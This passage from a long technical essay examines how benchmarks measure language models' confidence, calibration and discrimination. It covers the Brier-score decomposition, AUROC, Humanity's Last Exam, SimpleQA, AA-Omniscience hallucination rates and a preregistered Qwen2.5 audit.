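and miscalibration is

weaker: ¼ × (0.90 − 0.40)² + ¾ × (0.033 − 0.20)² = 0.083

stronger: ¼ × (0.90 − 0.80)² + ¾ × (0.033 − 0.067)² = 0.003.

| | Own answers: weaker | Own answers: stronger | Every option: weaker | Every option: stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.263 | 0.090 |
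| Miscalibration term | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.003 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0 | 0.0075 | 0.101 |
| Uncertainty term | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

Resolution is now about thirteen times as high for the stronger model, and it accounts for slightly more than half of the improvement in the Brier score. The rest is still calibration, because 0.90 remains too high for both models but is much closer for the stronger one. (Researchers who score this way should base their error bars on the number of questions. A hundred questions give 400 statements, but the four probabilities for each question must add up to 1, so the statements aren't independent.)

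People show a similar pattern. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* compared experts and nonexperts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were generally less overconfident, but their resolution on their own answers was about as low as the nonexperts'. That similarity is a poor reason to conclude that the experts knew no more about climate science. Lichtenstein and colleagues report 16 experiments with two-option questions, in which average accuracy ranged from 43% to 92% but average confidence only from 65% to 86%. Confidence rose with accuracy, but by less, so people tended to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Their apparent calibration therefore depended partly on how much they knew.

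Each kind of scoring therefore tests a different version of the claim that better models only sound better. Own-answer scoring can test whether confidence figures improve without separating right answers from wrong ones any better. In the example, ECE falls from 0.50 to 0.10 while AUROC stays at 0.50, even though the stronger model knows much more. To test whether models can tell true statements from equally plausible false ones, researchers need fixed statements. Neither kind of scoring shows whether wrong answers are becoming more convincing to people, unless researchers also collect readers' confidence in the answers.

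### The ceiling on own-answer resolution

Because resolution can't exceed the uncertainty term, a model that is right 95% of the time can have an own-answer resolution of at most 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and only if it identifies every one of its errors. Forecaster B, with 30 wrong answers out of 100, had a resolution of 0.06 despite an AUROC of only 0.79. Ranking models by raw own-answer resolution therefore penalizes accurate models for having few errors to detect.

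The uncertainty term can also give a more accurate model a worse Brier score. The term is 0.09 at 10% accuracy, rises to 0.25 at 50%, and falls back to 0.09 at 90%. Suppose a model answers 10% of a set of hard questions correctly and always states 10% confidence, while its successor answers 50% correctly and always states 50% confidence. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the successor's own-answer Brier score is much worse (0.25 against 0.09), even though it answers five times as many questions correctly.

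Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested that this term "might be called 'knowledge'" when people choose between two options. The name is reasonable there because accuracy seldom falls far below half, so a lower value nearly always means more knowledge. It doesn't suit free-form questions, where a model may get almost everything wrong. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) treats the term as comparable only within one model and dataset. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) omits it when comparing several kinds of self-assessment by the same model, since it is identical for all of them.

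### Dividing by the uncertainty term

Dividing resolution by a(1 − a) removes the ceiling. This normalised resolution runs from 0 to 1 whatever the model's accuracy. The 95% accurate model that spots all its errors gets 1, and B gets 0.06 / 0.21, or 0.29. *Measures of discrimination skill in probabilistic judgment* (Yaniv, Yates and Smith, 1991) developed a measure of this kind for human judges. The measure gives the percentage of the variance in outcomes that a judge's probability estimates account for, and it corrects the small-sample bias in Murphy's resolution.

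The equivalent for the log score is the information that confidence provides about correctness, divided by the entropy of the accuracy. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) computed this ratio from the token probabilities of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On 5,000 trivia questions, the most accurate model, Gemma 2, answered 63% correctly and scored 0.15, while the least accurate, Llama 3 without post-training, answered 48% correctly and scored 0.30. On a second set of questions, the models' rankings by this ratio and by accuracy were uncorrelated. Four models are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

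Dividing by the uncertainty term gives every model the same maximum score, but each model is still graded on a different set of errors. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, argue that this makes AUROC for detecting errors incomparable between models. Their argument concerns image classifiers but applies equally to language models. One model may make careless errors that are easy to detect, while another makes only subtle ones. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) adds that even changing how confidence is computed can bias the comparison if it changes the classifier's predictions, because the errors to be detected then change too.

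Some evidence suggests the problem is less serious than it sounds. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) tested 523 image classifiers and found a correlation of only 0.03 between AUROC and accuracy. The classifier with the highest AUROC also had the fourth-highest accuracy. So models don't get a higher AUROC simply by making more mistakes. But a comparison between two particular models can still be unfair, even without an overall trend.

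*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) shows that similar gains can have different causes. The study asked 33 models to answer 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and to give their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Own-answer AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.77 between Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, and from 0.71 to 0.80 between Anthropic's Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. Of the questions that Gemma 3 had got wrong with at least 70% confidence, Gemma 4 answered 83% correctly, and it was hardly less confident on those it still got wrong. Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of the equivalent errors by Opus 4.1, but its average confidence on the rest fell from 89% to 81%. Gemma's gain therefore came mostly from correcting confident errors, and Opus's from lower confidence in the errors that remained. Normalised resolution would not distinguish between these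 two kinds of improvement.

Dividing doesn't help with noise either. When Cacioli split the questions into six subject groups, half of the results for one model on one group were based on 20 errors or fewer, and some on as few as two. The typical 95% interval for AUROC was 0.2 wide.

Grading mistakes can also change the ranking. In an earlier version of the four-model study, Cacioli had reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence. But the automatic grader had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, largely because it did not recognise a right answer inside a longer sentence. With a better grader, Mistral fell from first to third of the four models, and the ranking was no longer the exact reverse of the accuracy ranking. With fixed statements, a grading mistake would at least give every model the same wrong label.

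### Fixed statements for free-form questions

Multiple-choice tests come with fixed statements to judge, but an open question such as "Where was this composer born?" does not. One solution is to pool several models' answers to each question, adding the correct answer if no model gave it. Every model then judges every candidate answer, for example by P(True), the probability it gives to the answer being true. If three models answer "Linz", "Graz" and "Linz" and the composer was born in Steyr, the pool contains three statements, one of them true. All the models are then graded on the same wrong answers and have the same base rate of true statements.

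Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Generalized Correctness Models* to test whether models are especially good at judging their own answers. Five models each judged the answers of all five, with P(True) as the confidence signal. The AUROCs were as follows.

| Answers by | Judge: Mistral 7B | Judge: Qwen2.5 7B | Judge: Llama 3.1 8B | Judge: Qwen3 8B | Judge: Gemma 3 4B |
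|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.633 | 0.758 | 0.742 | 0.844 | 0.736 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.553 | 0.695 | 0.720 | 0.823 | 0.693 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.532 | 0.679 | 0.717 | 0.819 | 0.678 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.506 | 0.710 | 0.716 | 0.794 | 0.633 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.520 | 0.727 | 0.677 | 0.822 | 0.587 |

Mistral beats Gemma by 0.633 to 0.587 on the diagonal, where each model judges its own answers, but Gemma beats Mistral in all five rows, where both judge the same answers. Xiao and colleagues found that models had no consistent advantage in judging their own answers, and that the best judges tended to be the models that were stronger overall.

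The false answers in the pool still have to be plausible. Otherwise almost any model can reject them, and the test can't show whether a model distinguishes truth from plausibility. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inside-Out* that if the question is whom someone married, a person drawn at random from the world's population is a trivially wrong answer. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) merged the options of several reading-comprehension questions into one list and found that 82% to 97% of models' choices still came from the question's own four options, compared with 20% expected by chance. When the researchers replaced the wrong options with correct answers to unrelated questions, every text model did at least as well as on the ordinary multiple-choice test.

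Models' own errors are harder to reject, but a pool of answers sampled from a single model has other problems. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions and still had to add the correct answer in 64% of cases. The false answers in the pool are also ones that model is likely to give, so another model may reject them easily and appear to know more than it does. A model may also favour its own answer over another model's, a bias that *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) tries to reduce.

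Taking equal numbers of answers from each model helps, as does comparing two models only on answers written by others, but the result can still be unclear. In the table above, Llama 3.1 is better than Qwen2.5 at judging both its own answers and Qwen2.5's, but Qwen2.5 is better on two of the three other sets. Both models average 0.714 over all five sets.

Researchers can also undo the design by accident. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* left out decisions it classed as ambiguous. These differed between judges, so the judges were not compared on exactly the same pairs of answers. The wording of the answers also matters. When Xiao and colleagues trained models to predict whether answers were correct, the phrasing contributed substantially to the predictions, beyond the question and the option chosen. Short answers in a uniform format make it harder for a judge to score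 well by recognising how mistaken answers are phrased.

Scoring a model on fixed statements, even well-chosen ones, tests whether it can recognise the right answer, which is easier than producing it. Gekhman and colleagues trained a classifier on a model's internal states. For 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Fixed-statement scoring based on the classifier would count these facts as known, but a user who asked the model these questions would almost never get the right answers.

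## Which evaluations keep calibration and discrimination apart?

Some of the best-known evaluations of language models' knowledge report each model's accuracy and calibration, but no measure of discrimination. One is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Each model had to give an answer and state its confidence in it as a percentage. The public leaderboard ranks models by accuracy and lists a calibration error beside it.

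### What a calibration error leaves out

This calibration error resembles ECE, but it squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root:

RMS calibration error = √(average of (bin's accuracy − bin's mean confidence)²).

*TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of automated proving in theoretical computer science, still uses it as the only measure of confidence.

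Squaring the error gives an estimate of the Brier score's miscalibration term, and the accuracy a gives the uncertainty term, a(1 − a). The leaderboard therefore supplies every term in Murphy's three-part split except resolution. If Scale AI also published each model's Brier score, which it could calculate from the same percentages, readers could work out the resolution.

In late November 2026, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 46% accuracy and a calibration error of 51, and GPT-5.4 Pro with 44% and 38. The uncertainty terms are both about 0.25, while the miscalibration terms are about 0.26 and 0.14. GPT-5.4 Pro's lower error could come from lower stated confidence on every answer, or from lower confidence mainly on the wrong ones. Only the second would help a user decide which answers to trust, and the leaderboard figures don't distinguish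 between the two.

In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at one large improvement. They compared each model's calibration error with the error it would have had if its percentages had been random numbers from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
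| o1 | 8.0 | 93 | 83 | 45 |
| o3-mini | 13.4 | 96 | 80 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 18.1 | 77 | 57 | 39 |
| o3 | 20.3 | 55 | 34 | 36 |

The calibration error was much lower for o3 than for o1, but o3 still did not do significantly better than random numbers. Most of o1's answers came with high confidence, whereas o3 spread its percentages almost evenly over the whole range, and Han and colleagues saw no strong relation between those percentages and accuracy. This is a clear case of calibration error improving without the confidence figures separating right answers from wrong ones any better, though it comes from one test and one prompt.

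In every row, the calibration error is close to the mean confidence minus the accuracy, so on this exam it measures little except average overconfidence. Three of the four errors are slightly smaller than that difference, which is impossible if the formula covers every answer, so the calculation probably leaves a few out.

Correcting mistakes in the exam can also lower a model's calibration error without changing its confidence. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes finding and revising faulty items. On the revised items, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 19% to 49% and its calibration error fell from 74 to 45. Accuracy and calibration error sum to 93 before the revision and 94 after it, which suggests that the model's confidence hardly changed and that its calibration error fell because more of its answers were marked correct.

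The way the organisers chose the questions also makes models look overconfident. They considered a question only if several leading models failed it or, on multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 70% confidence to a hundred answers. This filter removes the 70 questions it got right and keeps the 30 it got wrong, so the model looks overconfident on the remaining questions. Newer models avoid this only to the extent that their mistakes differ from those of the models used for filtering.

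Phan and colleagues suggested that a high calibration error indicates hallucination, or making things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives two extreme counterexamples. A model that always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero if all its answers are wrong, even though it made them all up, and an error of 100% if they are all right.

### Plots, bands and counts

Humanity's Last Exam took its confidence question from SimpleQA, an OpenAI test. For it, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, collected 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, each with a single indisputable answer. They measured calibration in two ways. First they asked each model for its best guess and a percentage, sorted the answers into 15 equal bands of confidence, and plotted accuracy against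 confidence. Then they asked each question 100 times, took the most frequent answer, and plotted its accuracy against its frequency in 30 groups of equal size.

All the plotted models gave percentages that were too high. The frequencies were closer to the accuracy, and for o1-preview they roughly matched it. By both methods, o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini, and GPT-4o better than GPT-4o mini.

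Wei and colleagues define calibration as whether models "know what they know", a phrase that describes discrimination at least as well. Their plots contain some evidence of discrimination, because accuracy rises with confidence, but resolution can be very low even when the curve rises. If 95 of 100 answers are in the top confidence band, confidence does little to separate right answers from wrong ones, however steep the curve is across the other five. Calculating resolution requires the number of answers in each band as well as the curve. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) repeats the stated-confidence plot for Chinese questions and has the same limitation.

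Another common approach is to count confident mistakes. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports the confidence of recent models from six companies, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in a test where the evidence for an answer was buried. Of 167 wrong answers, 120 (72%) had a stated confidence above 80. That is bad for anyone who took the figures literally, but what it implies about discrimination depends on how confident the models were when they were right. If 72% of the right answers were also above 80, that threshold was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. If 99% were, a figure below 80 was a good warning sign. The paper also sorts answers into bands of confidence, so a reader could work out which case is closer to the truth.

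Developers' own reports may give no confidence figures for factual questions. Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, as summarised in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, gives the shares of correct, incorrect and unsure responses on factual tests, and a net score of correct minus incorrect. On an internal set of difficult questions, the model was correct on 60.1% and unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong and a net score of about 33. "Unsure" is a crude confidence signal. Judging how well it discriminates would require knowing how many of the questions marked unsure the model would have answered correctly.

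### Scores that cover both parts

A Brier score alone doesn't show whether calibration or discrimination changed, but researchers sometimes use it as a calibration measure. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way in its main results, though it reports AUROC alongside it.

Reporting ECE with AUROC keeps calibration and discrimination apart. But the two numbers are on different scales, so readers can't add them up to see which contributed more to the total penalty. The full split avoids this problem.

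A simulation by Xia and colleagues shows a more serious problem, which also affects resolution. They gave each question a random difficulty between 0 and 1 and generated ten answers to it, each of which was right with a probability of one minus the difficulty. One of their forecasters used only the difficulty, so it gave all ten answers to a question the same confidence. Its ECE was 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83, which most researchers would call a good result. The AUROC came entirely from separating easy questions from hard ones. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, this forecaster could do no better than chance at picking the right one. Researchers can detect this problem by comparing the confidence given to right and wrong answers to the same question, as fixed-statement scoring allows.

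*On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* reports calibration and discrimination separately for 11 models on ten question sets, with 17 ways of asking for confidence. The models' stated confidence stayed high even on sets where accuracy was low. Larger models had lower ECE, about 0.1 for those with at least 70 billion parameters, but most of the improvement came from higher accuracy rather than lower overconfidence. Resolution was generally low but rose slightly with the most elaborate prompt, which asked for a best guess and a probability, explained what to take into account and gave five examples.

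The table below sorts the evaluations by what they report. All of them use own-answer scoring.

| Evaluation | What is scored | Calibration reported | Discrimination reported | Can the two be separated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, Scale Labs | Stated confidence | RMS calibration error | None | No |
| *TCSAlgBench* | Stated confidence in proofs | RMS calibration error | None | No |
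| SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues | Stated confidence; frequency of the answer in 100 samples | Plots | Only the slope of the plots | By eye at best |
| *Chinese SimpleQA* | Stated confidence | Plot | Only the slope of the plot | By eye at best |
| *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* | Stated confidence | Bands of confidence | Confidence of wrong answers | Yes, if the reader does the calculation |
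| Claude Mythos Preview report | Correct, incorrect and unsure responses | None | None | No |
| Xia and colleagues, main results | Five confidence signals | Brier score | AUROC | Partly, because the Brier score mixes them |
| Xia and colleagues, simulation | Artificial forecasters | ECE | AUROC | Yes |
| *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* | Stated confidence | ECE and miscalibration term | Resolution | Yes |
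| *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* | Stated confidence, agreement among samples, internal states | ECE and miscalibration term | Resolution | Yes |

### The Qwen2.5 audit

The last study in the table is a preregistered audit from October 2026. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg tested five open Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, including the 7-billion model with and without post-training. Three question sets tested factual recall: SimpleQA, PopQA questions about popular subjects, and PopQA questions about obscure ones. The other three tested reasoning, with school arithmetic from GSM8K, easy problems from MATH, and hard problems from MATH. Each of the 30 combinations of model and question set had 500 questions, of which 100 were for the final test. People checked 200 of the automatic grades and agreed with 195.

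The preregistered calibration ranking did not hold on pooled data, where each signal covered somewhat different questions, so Ghosh and colleagues also compared the signals on the 842 test questions that had all three. The models got 28% of these right.

| Signal | ECE, 15 bins | ECE, 10 bins | Miscalibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
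| Internal states | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the best ECE but the worst Brier score. Agreement among samples was about 0.006 worse than stated confidence on the Brier score's miscalibration term, but 0.032 better on resolution. Its resolution was still less than a third of the 0.20 uncertainty term, so it missed most of the difference between right and wrong answers. ECE comparisons also depend on the number of bins, since stated confidence and the reading of internal states had practically the same ECE with ten bins but clearly different ones with fifteen.

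According to the audit, stated confidence has a good ECE because it clusters near the base rate. In nine of the ten combinations that contributed questions, stated confidence never rose above 50%. Forecaster A was perfectly calibrated for the same reason, because it gave every answer a confidence of 70%, the base rate.

But those modest figures come from recalibration, not directly from the Qwen models. When the researchers asked for percentages, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses. The signal in the table comes from a different prompt, which offered five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and the researchers recalibrated it separately for each combination of model and question set. If a model chooses "certain" every time and is right 28% of the time, recalibration turns every "certain" into 28%, which gives an excellent ECE but zero resolution. The 0.037 is therefore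 evidence that the recalibration worked, not that small Qwen models express low confidence in their answers.

Pooling different sets of questions can also inflate resolution. Suppose a model gets 10% right on one set and 50% on another of equal size, and a confidence signal gives every answer the accuracy of its set. The signal's resolution is 0.04, higher than the 0.032 for stated confidence in the audit, although it does not separate right answers from wrong ones within either set. Some of the resolution of stated confidence, possibly most of it, may come from such differences between sets. Agreement among samples probably benefited from pooling too, but if both signals gained the same amount, agreement's lead within each set is greater than two to one.

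The 842 questions also mix factual recall with arithmetic and mathematics, so the audit is weaker evidence about factual knowledge than its size suggests. The results may make stated confidence look better than it is, because the preregistered rules excluded it wherever a model used fewer than three different values. The rules excluded the 7-billion-parameter model without post-training, which used essentially two labels, "certain" and "no idea". As a result, it could not be compared with its post-trained version as planned.

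The results did not support another prediction, that the pattern of disagreement between the signals would depend on features of the question. Stated confidence was below 50% and agreement above 50% in 86 cases, while the reverse was true in only 9. But this imbalance is mostly a product of the threshold, because recalibrated confidence almost never exceeds 50%.

The audit found some support for the prediction that internal states reveal uncertainty earlier in processing for factual questions than for reasoning. The test's classifiers predicted whether a model's ten answers would disagree. However, in 9 of 11 factual combinations, a simple classifier given only the words of the question did about as well at first. Like the forecaster in the simulation, it could have been identifying hard questions without any information about the answers.

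### One model, three prompts

The researchers also tested whether a model's stated confidence stays similar when the prompt asking for it changes. One prompt asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, and another offered the five labels. The third let the model answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for passing. They required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair of prompts. The correlations were 0.13 between the number and the labels, 0.25 between the labels and the choice to pass, and −0.07 between the number and the choice to pass.

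Under those rules, answering is worthwhile when a model's confidence is above two-thirds. At 90% confidence, the expected gain is 0.7 points. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had given a confidence of 90 or more.

Ties account for part of these low correlations. Nearly nine out of ten numbers are at least 90, and the third prompt allows only two responses, so there are few differences in confidence to rank. Even a model whose uncertainty was stable across prompts would not have produced very high correlations. But anyone using the figures will still find that the questions on which a model appears least confident depend on the prompt.

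This is a serious problem when a benchmark compares models using a single prompt, as Humanity's Last Exam does. A new model may look better calibrated only because it responds differently to that prompt. Han and colleagues saw this when they tested o3 on GSM8K, where it gets about 97% right. With the usual prompt, its average confidence was 84% and its calibration error was 24. When they also asked it to explain its confidence score, the average rose to 90% and the error fell to 9, though o3 never gave the explanation. The same change did not affect the calibration error of the other three models.

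Prompts can also bias comparisons between small and large models. In *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave the most reliable confidence scores when the prompt simply asked for the probability that the answer was correct. Adding examples and other material made their scores much less reliable. Larger models did best with the elaborate prompt that included these additions, and their confidence was typically within 7 points of their accuracy. A researcher who used only the elaborate prompt would therefore find a larger benefit from size than one who used only the simple prompt. Testing every model with several prompts and reporting the range of results would show how much of a difference between models depends on the wording.

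### Should confidence survive rewording?

Xia and colleagues argue that, besides calibration and discrimination, a good confidence signal should give similar figures when only the wording changes. They tested five signals on nine models, using four sets of open factual questions. Robustness measures how little the confidence in an answer varies when the prompt is reworded. Stability measures how little it varies when the answer is reworded, for example from "ovary" to "the ovary". Sensitivity measures how much more confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between equivalent ones.

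P(True) had the highest AUROC but was not very robust. In one example, its confidence in a GPT-4o answer ranged from 0.38 to 1.00 depending on the prompt, while GPT-4o's stated confidence in the same answer ranged from 5% to 95%. Stated confidence was the least robust signal overall, but it was more robust in large models such as GPT-4o than in the smaller OLMo models. The very low correlations for small Qwen models may therefore overstate the problem for today's leading models.

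These measures are most useful alongside AUROC, since they don't depend on which answers are right. A signal with higher confidence in wrong answers than in right ones could have excellent sensitivity. Recalibration also makes them misleading. Platt scaling had one of the best AUROCs and Brier scores but was less sensitive than random numbers. It keeps a model's answers in the same order, so it was less sensitive than the raw probabilities only because it shrank the gaps between confidence scores. Xia and colleagues left out agreement among samples because their measures already require many samples, so it remains unclear how this signal, the audit's best, would have done.

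Rewording a question can change a model's answer as well as its confidence. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, put each question to a model in up to 30 different wordings. If any wording produced the right answer, they treated the original error as a failure to use knowledge the model had. If none did, and the model never expressed doubt, they treated the knowledge as missing or out of reach. About ten wordings were enough to classify most errors. A test that includes each question only once counts both kinds of error as the same mistake.

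Kim and colleagues also found that hallucination detection methods flagged responses in which the model expressed doubt more often than they flagged confident errors. If a test counts both as errors, a method can get a good AUROC largely by detecting phrases like "I'm not sure", which readers can see for themselves. Of the 91 conference papers they reviewed with "hallucination" in the title, only 23% treated detecting hallucinations and estimating uncertainty as different tasks.

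## What do benchmarks that reward "I don't know" measure?

Many tests of factual knowledge give zero points both for a wrong answer and for no answer, so guessing can't lower a model's score. Others deduct points for wrong answers, which makes "I don't know" the better response when a model's answer is likely enough to be wrong. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, released a test of this kind called AA-Omniscience in November 2025.

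It has 6,000 questions in 42 topics, in areas such as law, health, business and software engineering. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain that GPT-5 wrote the questions from academic and industry sources, and that they tried each question on models from many companies to keep the set difficult. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models have no access to the web, and the prompt tells them that admitting they don't know is better than getting the answer wrong. Another model then grades each response as right, partly right, wrong or declined. The two main measures are

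index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined).

A right answer adds a point to the index, a wrong one subtracts a point, and declining to answer counts as zero. Jackson and colleagues intend the hallucination rate to show how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one.

Only three of the 36 models tested at launch had an index above zero: Claude 4.1 Opus, with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right with a hallucination rate of 48%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, but got only 16% right. As Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, a model that declined every question would have come fourth.

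Scores have risen quickly since then. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page ranked GPT-6 Astra first with an index of 44. The company then removed questions that had become too easy. At the start of November, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Argon's index was no higher than 46, so it can have answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

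### The arithmetic of declining

Forecaster B, from the earlier example, was confident about 60 of its 100 answers and doubtful about the other 40. The table shows its scores if it gives all 100 answers, withholds the 40 doubtful ones, or withholds 40 at random.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 70 | 30 | 0 | 100% | 40 |
| Declines the 40 doubtful answers | 54 | 6 | 40 | 13% | 48 |
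| Declines 40 at random | 42 | 18 | 40 | 31% | 24 |

The hallucination rate mixes a model's willingness to answer with its ability to tell which of its answers are wrong. Declining at random requires no such ability, yet it produces about four fifths of the fall in the rate. A model that answers every question has a rate of 100% even if it gives 99 right answers and one wrong one.

Declining at random lowers B's index from 40 to 24, which makes the index look like the better measure here, but it falls only because B is right more than half the time. If a model with 30 right and 70 wrong answers declines 40 at random, it keeps 18 right and 42 wrong, and its index rises from −40 to −24. Nearly every model at launch gave more wrong answers than right ones, so most could have improved both measures by declining at random.

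The share of attempted answers that are right is a more useful figure. Declining questions at random leaves it at 70%, while declining the doubtful ones raises it to 90%. But it also rises when a model knows more, so it can't isolate discrimination when two models differ in knowledge.

One of the two published measures can also improve while the other worsens. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on AA-Omniscience than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate was also 14 points higher. A reader who saw only the hallucination rate would think the newer model was worse.

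### Hallucination rate and model size

Artificial Analysis plots accuracy, hallucination rate and index against the number of parameters for models whose weights are public. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rose with size, but larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Size also predicted the index poorly.

In March 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page gave figures for over 200 models, including the Qwen3.5 family. The table below shows six of these models. The accuracy and hallucination rate come from the page, and the other columns are calculated from them. If a model could run with or without step-by-step reasoning, the figures are for the version with it.

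| Parameters (billions) | Right | Wrong | Attempted answers that are right | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1% | 36% | 3% | 37% | −35 |
| 4 | 13% | 70% | 16% | 80% | −57 |
| 9 | 15% | 70% | 17% | 82% | −56 |
| 27 | 21% | 63% | 25% | 80% | −42 |
| 122 | 25% | 64% | 28% | 85% | −40 |
| 397 | 31% | 61% | 34% | 89% | −30 |

The smallest model has by far the lowest hallucination rate, but 97% of the answers it attempts are wrong. The largest has the highest rate because it rarely declines to answer, yet it gives fewer wrong answers than the models with 4 and 9 billion parameters and more than twice as many right ones. These results don't show whether the larger models are better or worse at recognising their own mistakes.

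Other families don't follow the same pattern. Among the Gemma 3 models, the hallucination rate was 32% at 270 million parameters, 99% at 4 billion and 90% at 27 billion. For Llama 3.1 it was 42% at 8 billion, 75% at 70 billion and, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) announcement, 51% at 405 billion. These swings are hard to explain as a general effect of size on self-knowledge. The training each developer used to encourage or discourage guessing seems a likelier cause.

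On the September 2026 page, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate of any model, at 1%. Models with about a billion parameters had generally answered less than 10% of the questions correctly, so it probably declined to answer nearly every question.

Jackson and colleagues point to NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 as a small model that did better than its size would suggest. In the March figures, its index is −43, against −56 for the Qwen3.5 model of the same size. But both models were right on 17% of the questions they attempted. Nemotron attempted 65% of the questions and Qwen3.5 attempted 85%. If Qwen3.5 had declined enough extra questions at random, its results would have been practically the same as Nemotron's. Nemotron may still know less overall but have some ability to tell what it doesn't know, though its better index isn't evidence of this.

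### How to separate willingness from discrimination

With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile when a model's confidence is above 50%. If a wrong answer loses k points and a right one earns one point, the break-even confidence is k/(1 + k), which is one third for a penalty of half a point and three quarters for a penalty of three. The AA-Omniscience prompt doesn't include the penalty, so the break-even confidence can't be calculated from it. One model may answer at 30% confidence and another only at 80%, even though both are following the instructions.

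A model's threshold for answering can change with its reasoning effort. In the March figures, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate rose from 61% at medium effort to 80% at the highest. At the highest effort, it answered about 13 more questions in every hundred and got roughly half of those extra questions right, so its index stayed close to zero.

The choice of penalty can also change the ranking. In version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 had about 68 right and 22 wrong answers per hundred questions. Gemini 4 Carbon had about 59 right and 5 wrong, going by its index and hallucination rate. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could deduct only half a point for a wrong answer. On the same answers, that would put the two models practically level, at about 57 each, and any smaller penalty would put Fable 5.1 ahead. An earlier comment by Artificial Analysis (2026) on Claude Fable 5 fits this pattern,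 since it attributed that model's score to high accuracy and not to few hallucinations. (Strictly, the score was not all its own, because Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions in its place.)

Fable 5.1 attempted about 27 more questions per hundred than Gemini 4 Carbon. If it had withheld its 27 least certain answers, it might have ended up with fewer errors than Carbon or with more. One result per model can't settle this, but researchers could collect the missing data in several ways:

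- They could repeat the test with several stated penalties, such as a quarter of a point, one point and three points. Each model would then have a curve of errors against questions answered, and researchers could compare models that answered the same number.
- They could ask for a confidence figure and a best guess on every question, including those the model would rather decline. They could then apply any threshold afterwards and calculate AUROC.
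- At a minimum, they could ask for a best guess on the questions that a model declined. For B, this would be enough to recover its AUROC of 0.79, with each response counted simply as "answered" or "declined".

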